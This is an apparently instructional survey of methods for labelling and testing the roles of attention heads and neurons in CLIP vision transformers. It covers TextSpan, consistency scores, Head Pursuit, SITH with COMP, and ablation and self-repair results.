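The prompt for the general pool asked for short descriptions of one characteristic at a time and gave examples such as "Warm indoor scene". Such descriptions resemble captions more than single words do, which may be why they did better than an equally large pool of common words. The class-specific pool was about eight times larger, and ChatGPT wrote it from the class names of the same benchmark used to measure accuracy, though the prompt forbade mentioning the names themselves. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these two advantages.

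### What 72.77% accuracy means

The whole replacement lowers accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points from the intact model's 75.25%. Averaging the MLPs accounts for 1.1 points of this drop, and the changes to the early attention layers and the projection onto texts together account for the remaining 1.4, roughly.

The high accuracy at $m=60$ is weak evidence that the chosen texts describe the head well. A head of ViT-L/14 can write in only 64 independent directions, the rank that Gentile and colleagues give for its value-output matrix, plus a few more from biases and the final normalization. TextSpan first projects the texts into this small space, so almost any 60 different texts would span most of it.

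The comparison with random vectors is more informative, particularly at small $m$. Even the best random vectors, which TextSpan picked by the same rule, preserved less accuracy than the general sentences. Text embeddings therefore align with these heads' useful directions better than random vectors do. This result applies to the set of directions as a whole, which can preserve accuracy even if some of its texts are misleading names.

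### How a label can mislead

TextSpan can only return texts from its pool. If the pool in the example lacked "striped", round two would pick "scarlet", whose leftover (0, 0.6) points exactly along the axis for stripes. The labels "red" and "scarlet" would then explain 100% of the variance, and a reader would conclude that the head represents only shades of red. Neither explained variance nor reconstruction accuracy would reveal the mistake.

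The same thing can happen in any round after the first, because each new label stands for what remains of its text after the algorithm has removed the earlier picks. By the sixtieth text, what remains may have little to do with the text's ordinary meaning, so the first few labels are the safest to read literally.

Gandelsman and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why some heads have no clear role. The pool may lack a fitting description, the head may have no coherent property, or it may have one only in combination with other heads. Gentile and colleagues tried a different pool, made up of words and phrases from the public knowledge graph ConceptNet 5.5. They had a vision-language model rate how well the labels fitted the matching images, and concluded that TextSpan's descriptions were too coarse with either pool. Their own method labels separate directions inside a head.

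Gandelsman and colleagues also used early results to expand the pool of general sentences. After a first set of ChatGPT descriptions, they saw certain patterns and asked for more sentences of those kinds, such as more colours and more letters. This is a sensible way to fill gaps, but it affects how specialized a head appears. If the pool had only one sentence about letters, a head that distinguishes letters could get only one letter label out of five, and it would look mixed. Properties that went unnoticed in the first results got no extra sentences.

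TextSpan can choose a label that doesn't make sense, because the text encoder assigns a vector to any string and TextSpan works only with the vectors. For example, the first label for head 3 of layer 20 is "Intrica wood carvingte", apparently a garbled version of "Intricate wood carving".

A label also describes only the positive end of its axis. Variance is the same for a direction and its opposite, so in the example the image at (−2, 0) contributed as much to the selection of "red" as the image at (2, 0). The images at the negative end might be green, colourless, or alike in some other way that can't be inferred from the word "red". The method can even select a text that matches none of the images, because dot products of −0.3 and −0.1 vary exactly as much as 0.1 and 0.3.

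Gandelsman and colleagues checked the positive end of each label's axis by retrieving the images whose head contributions had the largest dot products with the label. For three randomly chosen heads and the top ten labels of each, the retrieved images matched the text in most cases. They also drew heatmaps for the texts with the most negative coefficients, which show where in an image a head's contribution points away from a label's direction. Fully interpreting a head would require looking at the images at both ends of each axis and describing the negative end separately.

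TextSpan returns a list of texts, so giving a head a single name such as "shapes" or "colours" takes a further step, which Gandelsman and colleagues did by hand. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) automated this step for several CLIP models. A person named the common property for each of five heads, and ChatGPT used these as examples to name the rest. Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, used the same procedure on six models, and their examples show that a name may not fit all of a head's texts. The five texts for one head named "Material" include woven fabric and shattered glass, but also "Nighttime illumination" and "A photo of food".

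## Judging whether a head specializes in one property

Gandelsman and colleagues gave names such as "Colors" and "Letters" to nine of the heads they labelled in ViT-L/14. Their appendix lists the first five texts for all 64 late heads, and many of those lists fit no single name. The table shows examples of both kinds, where L22.H11 means head 11 of layer 22.

| Head | Property | Some of its first five texts |
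|---|---|---|
| L22.H11 | Colour | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Image with a red color" |
| L22.H1 | Shape | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" |
| L22.H0 | Texture | "Artwork with woven basket design", "Image with houndstooth patterns" |
| L23.H10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people", "The number fifteen" |
| L22.H8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" |
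| L22.H6 | Animals | "Curious wildlife", "Majestic soaring birds", "An image with cats" |
| L21.H11 | Geographic location | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" |
| L22.H2 | Kind of place | "Cozy home interior", "Urban subway station" |
| L21.H4 | None | "An image with dogs", "A picture of a bridge", "A photo with the letter R" |
| L22.H9 | None | "A photo of food", "Hands in an embrace", "Futuristic technology display" |
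| L23.H1 | None | "Photograph taken in a retro diner", "Intense athlete", "Antique historical artifact" |
| L23.H9 | None | "Ornate cathedral", "Image with a seagull", "A clover" |

The position of the texture head is uncertain. The 2023 paper's main table lists it as L23.H12, but the appendix lists the same five texts under L22.H0. The appendix is probably right, because when Madasu and colleagues labelled the same model's heads, they named L22.H0 "Patterns" and it got their highest consistency score, which L23.H12 did not.

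Some properties appear in the lists of several heads. Four heads in layers 21 and 22 have lists of colours and tones, and three have lists of countries and regions. Other heads have nearly uniform lists. L22.H7, for example, has one text for each season, plus "Posed shot". *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) notes that more than one study has reported letter-reading heads in the late layers. The counting head is harder to interpret because its texts mix the number of people in a picture with written numbers. It may respond to groups, to printed digits, or to both.

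### Why a list can look mixed

Gandelsman and colleagues' three explanations for mixed heads lead to different predictions. If the description pool lacks a text for the head's property, adding suitable texts should make the head's list of descriptions more uniform. If the head's role appears only in combination with other heads, the sum of their outputs should be easier to label than each output alone. Suppose "striped" has the direction (1, 0), one head adds (1, 1) and another adds (1, −1). Each output matches "striped" only partly, but their sum, (2, 0), matches its direction exactly. If the head has no coherent property, neither adding texts nor summing outputs will help.

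Some evidence from other models suggests that heads share roles. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) removed heads one at a time and found that information flow from image to text was spread over many heads. It therefore switched to removing many heads at once, 75% by default, to estimate each head's contribution.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) doesn't use labels. It adds up the contributions within each of the 12 heads in a layer of a vision transformer and measures how unequal the 12 totals are, then does the same for random groups of dimensions. The real heads were only slightly more unequal than the random groups, and the difference was well within the variation across the dataset. This counts against the idea that a few heads make most of the contribution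 for any given image. But this measure would miss a colour head that is equally active on every image and writes a different vector for each colour.

### Entanglement and association scores

*Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* asked whether the names that ChatGPT gave to the heads are distinct. The study's entanglement score is the mean frequency with which heads have the same name. It gives no formula, but a natural reading is the share of heads whose name $C_h$ also belongs to another head:

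$$E=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{1}[\text{another head also has the name } C_h]$$

Here $H$ is the number of late heads, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Four heads named "Colors", "Colors", "Letters" and "Shapes" would score 0.5. The published values are consistent with a fraction of heads, since each equals a whole number divided by 48 (for ViT-B) or 64 (for ViT-L).

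The two ViT-L models scored 0.343 and 0.359, and the four ViT-B models scored between 0.437 and 0.541. The study concludes that larger models are less entangled. However, the score depends on how finely ChatGPT divides the properties. Two heads labeled "Locations" count as entangled, but they wouldn't if one were labeled "Countries" and the other "Landscapes". A low score also doesn't mean the heads are specialized, because a model full of mixed heads would score zero if each had a different label.

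The study's association score addresses this second problem. It is the share of heads for which a person judged that at least three of the five texts matched the head's name. In the ViT-L model trained on LAION data, that share was 56%.

### The Concept Consistency Score

Madasu and colleagues replaced the human judge with three language models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet. ChatGPT again assigned the names. If a head has the texts $T_1,\dots,T_5$, its Concept Consistency Score (CCS) is

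$$\mathrm{CCS}(h)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\mathbb{1}[T_i\text{ aligns with }C_h]$$

A text counts toward the score only if all three language models agree that it matches. A score of 5 is high, 3 is moderate, and 0 or 1 is low. To check the language models' judgments, one of the researchers judged 100 texts from three CLIP models. Agreement was strong, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.81 to 0.83.

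The table puts the scores side by side. DataComp is another public collection of images and texts.

| Model | Entanglement | At least 3 of 5 texts match, person judging | At least 3 of 5 match, language models judging | All 5 match, language models judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 0.437 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 0.520 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 0.500 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
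| ViT-B/16, LAION | 0.541 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 0.359 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION | 0.343 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.33 |

The third and fourth columns use the same threshold for the same six models, but their results are very different. For ViT-B/16 trained on LAION data, the share of consistent heads rises from 17% when a person judges to 77% when three language models judge, even though requiring all three to agree should have lowered it. The names may also have changed between the studies. The ranking of the models changes too. Both ViT-L models rank above every ViT-B model when a person judges, but OpenAI's ViT-L ranks second to last when language models judge.

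Vague names inflate the score because every text in the pool describes something visual, so a name like "Visual" or "Descriptive" can fit all five texts of a mixed head. Of the 21 heads with a score of 5 in the LAION-trained ViT-L, two are named "Descriptive", one "Descriptions" and one "Visual". One of these four is L23.H9, the head with the cathedral, the seagull and the clover. Without them, 17 of the 64 heads (27%) have a score of 5.

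### Removing the consistent heads

To test whether high-scoring heads matter to the model, Madasu and colleagues set the heads' attention weights to zero. This removes both the heads' direct effects and their influence on later layers. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent on Food-101, a set of food photographs, and Country-211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken.

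| Model | Heads removed (high / low CCS) | Food-101: intact | Without high | Without low | Country-211: intact | Without high | Without low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 10 / 4 | 88.73 | 76.35 | 87.36 | 22.81 | 10.72 | 21.79 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION | 13 / 6 | 86.63 | 67.54 | 81.40 | 20.45 | 7.49 | 16.87 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 16 / 11 | 93.07 | 90.75 | 92.79 | 31.91 | 23.21 | 30.63 |
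| ViT-L/14, LAION | 21 / 3 | 91.02 | 86.45 | 90.35 | 26.41 | 16.38 | 25.66 |

Removing the high-scoring heads lowers accuracy more in every row, but there are also more of them. In the LAION-trained ViT-L, accuracy on Food-101 falls by about 0.22 points per head removed in both groups. Madasu and colleagues therefore also removed the same number of heads chosen at random from the rest, averaging the results over five draws. Accuracy fell much less than when they removed the high-scoring heads, though the gap was smaller in larger models. They don't report matching the random heads by layer. Nine of the 21 high-scoring heads in the LAION-trained ViT-L are in layer 22 and only two are in layer 20, so part of the difference could come from the layer rather than from consistency.

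The trend has exceptions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, removing the low-scoring heads of the LAION-trained ViT-B/16 lowered accuracy from 82.82% to 75.38%, while removing the high-scoring heads lowered it only to 78.91%. On pictures of pet breeds, both ViT-L models became slightly more accurate when either group was removed.

These results show that the heads are important, but not that each one handles the property in its name. Another experiment comes closer to testing that. Removing only the location heads from a ViT-B/16 lowered accuracy on Country-211 from 22.81% to 14.09%, while removing heads with unrelated names had little effect. In the reverse test, on CIFAR-10 with a ViT-B/32, removing the object heads lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, compared with 0.6 for the location heads and 0.4 for the colour heads. The second result is weak because the differences are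 small and the starting accuracy of 87.6% doesn't match the 72% and 76% that the paper gives elsewhere for its two ViT-B/32 models.

Madasu and colleagues also link the high-scoring heads to social bias. They ranked photographs of faces by similarity to neutral prompts about 104 occupations, such as "A biologist". They then measured skew, which is how over-represented the most over-represented group was among the top 900 photographs. On the FairFace dataset, removing the high-scoring heads of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 lowered the skew from 64.61 to 55.55 for race and from 40.19 to 38.21 for gender. In OpenAI's ViT-L, the skew for race rose slightly, from 59.28 to 59.75, although they describe the reduction as consistent across models.

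They conclude that the heads most important to CLIP's performance also contribute most to its bias. But they don't report the skew after removing random or low-scoring heads. A damaged model that ranked faces almost at random would also show less skew, so the reduction could be a side effect of the lost accuracy.

### Concept entropy

*DeAR* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts heads into roles to adapt CLIP to new classification tasks. The researchers ran TextSpan on the last four layers of a ViT-B/16 and embedded the resulting phrases with SBERT, a separate sentence encoder. A clustering algorithm then grouped the phrases by meaning and found 12 clusters, from which the researchers picked five as core properties: colour, shape, texture, object and location. Each phrase goes to the cluster whose centre is most similar to it, and no person or chatbot names the individual heads.

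If $P(c_j)$ is the fraction of a head's phrases that fall in cluster $c_j$, the head's concept entropy is

$$H(P)=-\sum_{j=1}^{k}P(c_j)\log_2 P(c_j)$$

A head whose five phrases all describe colour has an entropy of 0. If three describe colour, one describes shape and one describes objects, the entropy is 1.37. The maximum for $k$ clusters is $\log_2 k$. Ma and colleagues call heads with low entropy "attribute heads", those with high entropy "generalization heads", and those in between "mixed heads".

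Using the same clusters for every head removes the problem of vague names, but the result still depends on where the clusters divide. The texts for the head presented as a shape specialist include "A regular octagon" but also "Herringbone pattern" and "A polka dot", which could equally count as textures. High entropy may mean that a head serves many purposes, as the name "generalization head" suggests, or only that TextSpan described it badly.

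The adaptation method adds a trainable token to the image encoder for each of the five properties. A colour head can interact with the colour token but not with the other four, and generalization heads cannot interact with any of them. Ma and colleagues compared this arrangement with two uniform ones, averaging accuracy over 11 datasets.

| Treatment of the late heads | Classes seen in training | New classes | Harmonic mean |
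|---|---|---|---|
| All shielded from the new tokens | 81.25 | 80.12 | 80.68 |
| All open to the new tokens | 85.31 | 76.98 | 80.93 |
| According to the head's role | 85.94 | 79.73 | 82.72 |

Shielding some heads and opening others therefore works better than treating them all alike. To show that concept entropy identifies the right heads, the experiment would also need a control that randomly assigns the same number of heads to each role.

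### Testing the score by changing the heads

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, score heads against a property chosen in advance and then test the scores by intervening. They study models that generate text, including the language model Mistral-7B and the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT-7B. The output matrix of such a model has one direction for each token the model can produce. They keep only the directions for words about the property, such as country names, and use simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit to approximate the head's outputs with them. The score is the share of the head's variance that the approximation explains. A person or another model supplies the list of words that defines the property, so nobody has to name a head after seeing its texts.

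The test flips the sign of the highest-scoring heads' outputs while the model runs. For comparison, it does the same to ten random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Flipping eight of Mistral's heads, or 0.8% of the total, clearly reduced its performance on quiz questions whose answers are countries. Performance on other questions declined more gradually, and flipping random heads had no significant effect. A simpler method, which selects heads by the average score they give to country words, found heads whose flipping reduced performance on both kinds of question equally, so those heads were important for answering questions but not specialized in countries.

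In LLaVA, flipping 16 colour heads reduced the number of colour words in image captions to 18% of the original count, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed at 91%. For example, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater". Multiplying the outputs of 32 colour heads by 5 raised the count to 2.4 times the original. Different tasks can also share heads. Flipping the heads selected for recognizing digits also reduced accuracy on traffic signs, many of which contain numbers.

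A word list can still select the wrong heads. When Basile and colleagues looked for sentiment heads in another model, Gemma3, their method selected heads that produce individual letters because the list included words that the model splits into several tokens. They had to restrict the list to single-token words. The results also don't carry over directly to CLIP's image encoder, which has no output words to count.

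### What would show that a head is specialized

If the texts that describe a head all concern one property, that is a reason to test the head. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes ablation as the way to separate heads that drive a model's behaviour from heads that merely correlate with it. But a drop in overall accuracy after ablation isn't enough to show that a head specializes, since an important head may do many things. A specialized head may even hurt performance on some tasks. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) removed each of the 144 heads of a ViT-B CLIP model in turn and found that removing certain single heads improved image-text retrieval, by up to 1.2% in mean recall.

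If L22.H11 specializes in colour, removing it should affect tasks that require colour much more than equally difficult tasks that require shape. Removing a shape head should do the reverse, and removing random heads from the same layers should produce neither pattern. At least four heads in this model are described by lists of colours, so researchers would also need to remove them all together, because the others might compensate for the loss of one.

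The head's output also needs testing, because a head could pass the ablation test and still encode much information besides colour. Its first five texts may leave much of the output's variance unexplained. *Head Pursuit*'s score could measure how much the head encodes besides colour in CLIP, using a list of colour texts and an equally long list for each rival property. The lists would have to be short, because 50 texts on almost any subject would span most of a head's small output space.

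## Labelling separate directions inside a head

A head writes a different vector for every image, so a single name for the head doesn't specify what each vector represents. TextSpan's list for L22.H7 has one text for each season. The name "seasons" fits, but finding winter scenes or removing that cue requires the direction for winter, which the name doesn't provide. A single name is even less useful for a polysemantic head, which responds to several unrelated concepts. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes a four-layer transformer in which one head serves different functions in different contexts.

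Two methods label directions inside a head. ResiDual, by Basile and colleagues, finds the directions in the head's outputs on a set of images. SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), which Gentile and colleagues published in March 2026, finds them in the head's weights.

### Principal components of a head's output

Basile and colleagues apply principal component analysis to each head's outputs and describe the leading components with a few texts each. For L22.H8, the head for which TextSpan lists only letters, they analysed the outputs it writes to the patch tokens. The texts for the first component describe patterns, and those for the second describe letters.

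At the class token, however, the first component is the one that appears to represent letters. The patterns can reach the embedding only if a later head copies them from a patch to the class token.

ResiDual then learns one scaling factor for each component. With $c$ for a head's output, $\mu$ for its mean and $\phi_j$ for the components, it changes the output's deviation from the mean as follows:

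$$c-\mu\;\longrightarrow\;\sum_j \lambda_j\,\langle \phi_j,\,c-\mu\rangle\,\phi_j$$

Suppose a head's output deviates from the mean by 3 along "patterns" and by 1 along "letters". Multiplying these deviations by 0.2 and 2 gives 0.6 and 2, which would help a model read signs. ViT-L/14 has 384 heads with about 64 directions each, so scaling them all requires about 25,000 numbers, a tiny fraction of the model's weights.

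Basile and colleagues tested the method on 70 combinations of seven models and ten datasets, and report that it was as accurate as fine-tuning. The components therefore separate useful from useless variation well enough for simple scaling to work. This doesn't show that the text labels are correct, because the scaling factors don't depend on them.

Maiorca found that a late head's components depend on the image set, so a label or scaling factor learned on photographs may not suit sketches.

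### Reading and writing directions

Gentile and colleagues start from a head's value-output matrix $W_{VO}$, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a token. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into $r$ simple pieces. For a token $z$,

$$W_{VO}\,z=\sum_{j=1}^{r}\sigma_j\,\langle u_j,z\rangle\,v_j$$

The dot product measures how much of the reading direction $u_j$ the token contains. The head multiplies the result by the singular value $\sigma_j$ and writes it along the writing direction $v_j$. The reading directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the writing directions. Each head of ViT-L/14 has 64 pieces, so the heads in the last four layers have 4,096 in total.

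Suppose a head has two pieces. The first reads the direction (1, 0), has singular value 3 and writes along (0, 1). The second reads (0, 1), has singular value 1 and writes along (1, 0). For the token (0.5, 2), the first piece writes 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and the second writes 2 × 1 = 2. A piece with a small singular value can therefore still contribute a large part of the output if tokens have a large component along the direction it reads.

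To label a writing direction, Gentile and colleagues pass it through CLIP's final normalization and projection, which places it in the space shared with text. They then subtract an average image embedding from the result, and an average text embedding from each candidate concept's text embedding, to reduce the effect of the modality gap. Finding the directions requires no images, and they call the method data-free. The labels still depend slightly on data, however, because the average image embedding comes from CC12M, a large collection of captioned images.

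The final projection suits writing directions, because a head's direct effect passes through it. Using it for reading directions is harder to justify, because they describe tokens in the middle of the network, where the same vector may not mean what it means at the end. Gentile and colleagues found that, in the last layer, short lists of concepts reconstructed the reading directions slightly less well than the writing directions.

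### How COMP chooses the concepts

The candidates come from ConceptNet 5.5, which supplies about 1.35 million words and phrases. Gentile and colleagues approximate each direction with a weighted sum of a few of these words and phrases. They allow only nonnegative weights because a description such as "apple minus red" would be hard to interpret.

Orthogonal matching pursuit, restricted to nonnegative weights, could do this, but its lists often mix unrelated concepts. Gentile and colleagues therefore introduced Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (COMP), which adds a bonus for similarity to the concepts already on the list. With $r$ now standing for the unexplained part and $S$ for the concepts chosen so far, a candidate $g$ scores

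$$\mathrm{score}(g)=\langle r,g\rangle+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\langle g,s\rangle$$

The first concept picked gets no bonus. If $\lambda=0$, the method is ordinary nonnegative matching pursuit. Gentile and colleagues mostly use $\lambda=0.3$ and stop after five concepts.

Suppose the first pick is "red", and two candidates remain.

| Candidate | Match with the unexplained part | Similarity to "red" | COMP score |
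|---|---|---|---|
| scarlet | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.41 |
| hiking | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.28 |

Plain matching pursuit would pick "hiking", but COMP picks "scarlet". If the direction combines red with hiking, COMP's list is easier to read but less accurate. The bonus also gains influence with each round, because the unexplained part shrinks while the similarities between concepts stay the same. A coherent list is therefore weak evidence that the direction has a single meaning.

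Like TextSpan's labels, COMP's lists describe only one end of an axis. In COMP, the choice of end is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both $u_j$ and $v_j$ leaves the piece unchanged and the software may return either version.

### Examples from ViT-L/14

| Head | Writing direction | Concepts and weights |
|---|---|---|
| L23.H8 | 1st | pink red 0.31, red telephone 0.16, red and white factors 0.15, scarlet reds 0.15, red background 0.14 |
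| L22.H7 | 1st | late december 0.19, winterwear 0.18, barren trees in winter 0.17, winter buds 0.16, winter in valley 0.14 |
| L21.H11 | 4th | ocean beach 0.13, surf culture 0.12, sandiego 0.11, catalina island 0.11, southern california 0.02 |
| L20.H4 | 1st | two girls 0.21, doublepack 0.21, two combatants 0.19, comedy duos 0.17, two credit cards 0.16 |

These labels are more specific than TextSpan's. L22.H7 has a direction for winter, and L21.H11, which TextSpan associates with geographic locations in general, has one for the coast of southern California. The list for L20.H4 is the most convincing, because its phrases describe two girls, two fighters and two credit cards, which have little in common except their number. The phrase "southern california" has a weight of 0.02, so it adds almost nothing to the reconstruction. COMP may have chosen it mainly because it resembles the other four.

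The next four writing directions of L23.H8 are labelled purple, blue, orange, and a mixture of yellow and blue. Its reading directions are also labelled with colours, but the paired labels don't match. The head reads "yellowish" where it writes "red", and "yellow" where it writes "blue". If these labels were taken literally, a yellow patch would make the embedding bluer. The labels for reading directions are less reliable, so the pairs are better evidence that the head deals with colour than of exactly how it handles each colour.

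The same kind of mismatch occurs with locations. On the project page by Gentile and colleagues, the first piece of L22.H2 reads rooms in a house but writes outdoor places, such as "outdoor concert" and "outdoor stalls".

Some directions still mix unrelated concepts. The fifth writing direction of L22.H3 has the concepts "controlling wrist", "short jacket", "cool tankards", "small mug" and "wrist timepiece", which Gentile and colleagues summarize as miscellaneous objects. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* finds a similar problem in a convolutional CLIP model, which it splits into pairs of one neuron and one head. Many pairs capture narrower concepts than whole neurons do but still respond to unrelated images.

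### How well the lists reconstruct the directions

Gentile and colleagues compared COMP with plain nonnegative matching pursuit and with a list of the most similar concepts. They used 5, 10, 20 or 50 concepts and measured the cosine similarity between each direction and its reconstruction. A language model rated how coherent the lists were.

| Method | Reconstruction | Coherence of the list |
|---|---|---|
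| Most similar concepts | Poor, with little gain from more concepts | High |
| Plain matching pursuit | Strong | Lower, even with five concepts |
| COMP | Close to the original | High |

A small example shows why the concepts most similar to a direction can reconstruct it poorly. Suppose the direction for "red apple" is (0.8, 0.6), and the concepts are "apple" at (1, 0), "apples" at (0.98, 0.2) and "red" at (0, 1). The two most similar concepts are "apples" and "apple", but no nonnegative mix of them has a cosine above about 0.90 with the direction, because neither contains enough red. Matching pursuit picks "apples" first and then "red", and reconstructs the direction exactly.

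All three methods did better in the last layer than in the three before it. Gentile and colleagues suggest that earlier layers contain simpler visual features, which ConceptNet describes less well, and that the final projection fits those layers less well. ConceptNet gave better reconstructions than three smaller pools, including TextSpan's, partly because a larger pool has more vectors close to any direction, whether or not their meanings fit.

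No method reconstructed every direction well, even with 50 concepts. Yet when Gentile and colleagues replaced the last layer's singular vectors with the reconstructions, zero-shot accuracy hardly fell on ImageNet or on datasets of cars, flowers and pets. They suggest the missing part is noise with no meaning that words could express. It could also contain information that these four benchmarks don't test, such as the position of objects.

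The replacement affects only 16 of the model's 384 heads and leaves the other 23 layers intact. Its possible effect on accuracy depends on how much those 16 heads contribute, so Gentile and colleagues also measured accuracy with all 16 set to zero. If zeroing the heads barely lowers accuracy on a dataset, a small loss from the reconstructions on that dataset is little evidence that they are faithful.

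### What weights and activations reveal

The two methods study different parts of the same calculation. Adding the attention weights $\alpha_i$ and the projection $P$ to the decomposition gives the head's contribution to the image embedding, apart from constant offsets and the final rescaling:

$$c_{\text{head}}=\sum_j \sigma_j\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\,\langle u_j,z_i\rangle\Big)P v_j$$

The weights fix $\sigma_j$, $u_j$ and $v_j$, while the images determine the sum in brackets. SITH can therefore find a direction for printed letters even without images that contain text, but it can't measure how often the head uses that direction. ResiDual measures what the head writes for the chosen images, so it can miss anything rare in them.

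A principal component can also merge separate writing directions. Suppose a head has one direction for red and another for octagons, and a dataset contains many stop signs. The head writes strongly along both directions for a stop sign and along neither for most other images, so the first principal component lies between the two and seems to represent stop signs. This accurately summarizes the head's output on that dataset, but the weights would show that the head can write along the red direction without writing along the octagon one.

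The weights don't always determine a unique set of directions, however. If two singular values are equal, rotating the two writing directions within their plane, and the two reading directions in the same way, leaves the matrix unchanged, so the labels depend on which rotation the software returns. Singular vectors, like principal components, must also be at right angles to each other, but the directions for concepts such as red and orange need not be.

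Gentile and colleagues also searched CC12M for images that match each direction, ranking them by the similarity between the direction and the class token at the head's layer. The top images fitted the labels well. But the class token at that layer contains the output of many other heads, so a red car can match a "red" direction because a different head added the colour information. Ranking images by the bracketed sum in the formula would show when this particular head writes along the direction.

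### What fine-tuning changes

Gentile and colleagues used SITH to study how a head changes when CLIP learns a new task. They fine-tuned the value and output matrices in the last four layers of ViT-L/14 on flowers, pets or birds. They did this once with full updates and once with LoRA, which restricts the update to a low-rank matrix, here of rank 8. They then compared each head's writing directions before and after fine-tuning.

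Their similarity measure adapts one that Basile and colleagues had used to compare principal components across datasets. It pairs each old direction $v$ with a new direction $v'$ and computes $s_n=|\langle v,v'\rangle|\,\sigma\sigma'$ for each pair, so that strong directions count more. With $\sigma_n$ and $\sigma'_n$ for the old and new singular values, the similarity is

$$\mathrm{Sim}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_n s_n^2}{\sum_n(\sigma_n\sigma'_n)^2}}$$

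The similarity runs from 0 to 1, and it stayed high across the three datasets and both kinds of fine-tuning, so the main writing directions mostly stay in place. Weak directions could still change a great deal without lowering it much. If a head has two directions with strengths 2 and 1, and fine-tuning replaces the weaker one with an entirely new one of equal strength, the similarity is still $\sqrt{16/17}$, or about 0.97.

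The small changes relate to the new task. Gentile and colleagues subtracted the old value-output matrix from the new one, decomposed the difference, and labelled its writing directions with COMP. A language model rated most of these labels as relevant to the new task. For example, training on flowers produced the labels "alpine flowers" and "camelia flower", and training on birds produced "black catbird".

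They conclude that fine-tuning mainly reweights existing features and learns few new ones. The similarity measure supports their claim that the strong directions persist, but it can't show reweighting, because doubling all the new singular values would leave it unchanged. Testing for reweighting would require tracking how much each singular value changes along the directions that persist.

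## Describing neurons by what later attention heads do with them

Late attention heads copy information from the patch tokens to the class token, but MLP neurons in earlier layers compute much of that information. Labeling only the heads therefore leaves out the neurons that respond to something like snow or wings in a patch. ViT-B/32 has 36,864 neurons and only 144 heads, so a neuron might also have a narrower role than a head. In a 2024 paper, Gandelsman and colleagues set out to label the neurons. They argued that neither measuring a single neuron's direct effect nor ablating it reveals what it does.

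Direct effects reveal little about neurons because only the class token becomes the embedding. When a neuron responds to a dog's ear, it changes the token at the ear's position, which the model discards after the last layer. The neuron can affect the embedding directly only through its activation on the class token, and this effect hardly varies between images.

### Why removing a neuron reveals little

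Ablating a neuron in a running model captures its effect through every route to the output, but the prediction may not change if other neurons encode the same concept. Suppose an image scores 0.15 higher for "dog" than for "cat", and five neurons each contribute 0.03 of that difference. Removing any one neuron leaves a difference of 0.12, so the model still predicts "dog", while removing all five erases the difference. Gandelsman and colleagues describe most of CLIP's information as redundant in this way.

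Damage can also grow faster than the number of removed parts. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, studied image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks. Removing all blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times the total damage from removing each one separately.

In self-repair, later parts of the network make up for some of the loss from an ablation by changing their output. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter language model. A later attention layer often increased its contribution to the model's preferred next word. Some late MLPs, which normally lower that word's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

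Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair as the change in the score minus the change in the removed part's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta s-\Delta d$$

If a head adds 5 to a score and its removal lowers the score by only 3, self-repair is −3 − (−5) = 2. The measured self-repair varies widely from word to word, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeds the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improves the prediction.

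Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this compensation is already at work before anyone removes anything. In the example, a later neuron might always subtract 2 when the head adds 5. Removing the head also removes the reason for subtracting, so the score falls by 3. They call such a neuron a counterweight. To test the idea, they varied the strength $\lambda$ of a signal in language models that judge statements true or false, from 1 (intact) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed). If the idea is right, the contribution of a later unit $r$ should follow a straight line:

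$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

A counterweight has a negative slope $\gamma_r$. Of the 81 testable later units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two strengths in between, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

Real backups may exist as well. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked at eight known backup heads in GPT-2 Small and reports that ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone barely separated the backups from other heads. The ranking scored 0.60, where chance gives 0.50 and perfect separation gives 1. The score rose to 0.94 after the heads they back up were removed.

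### Following a neuron through one attention layer

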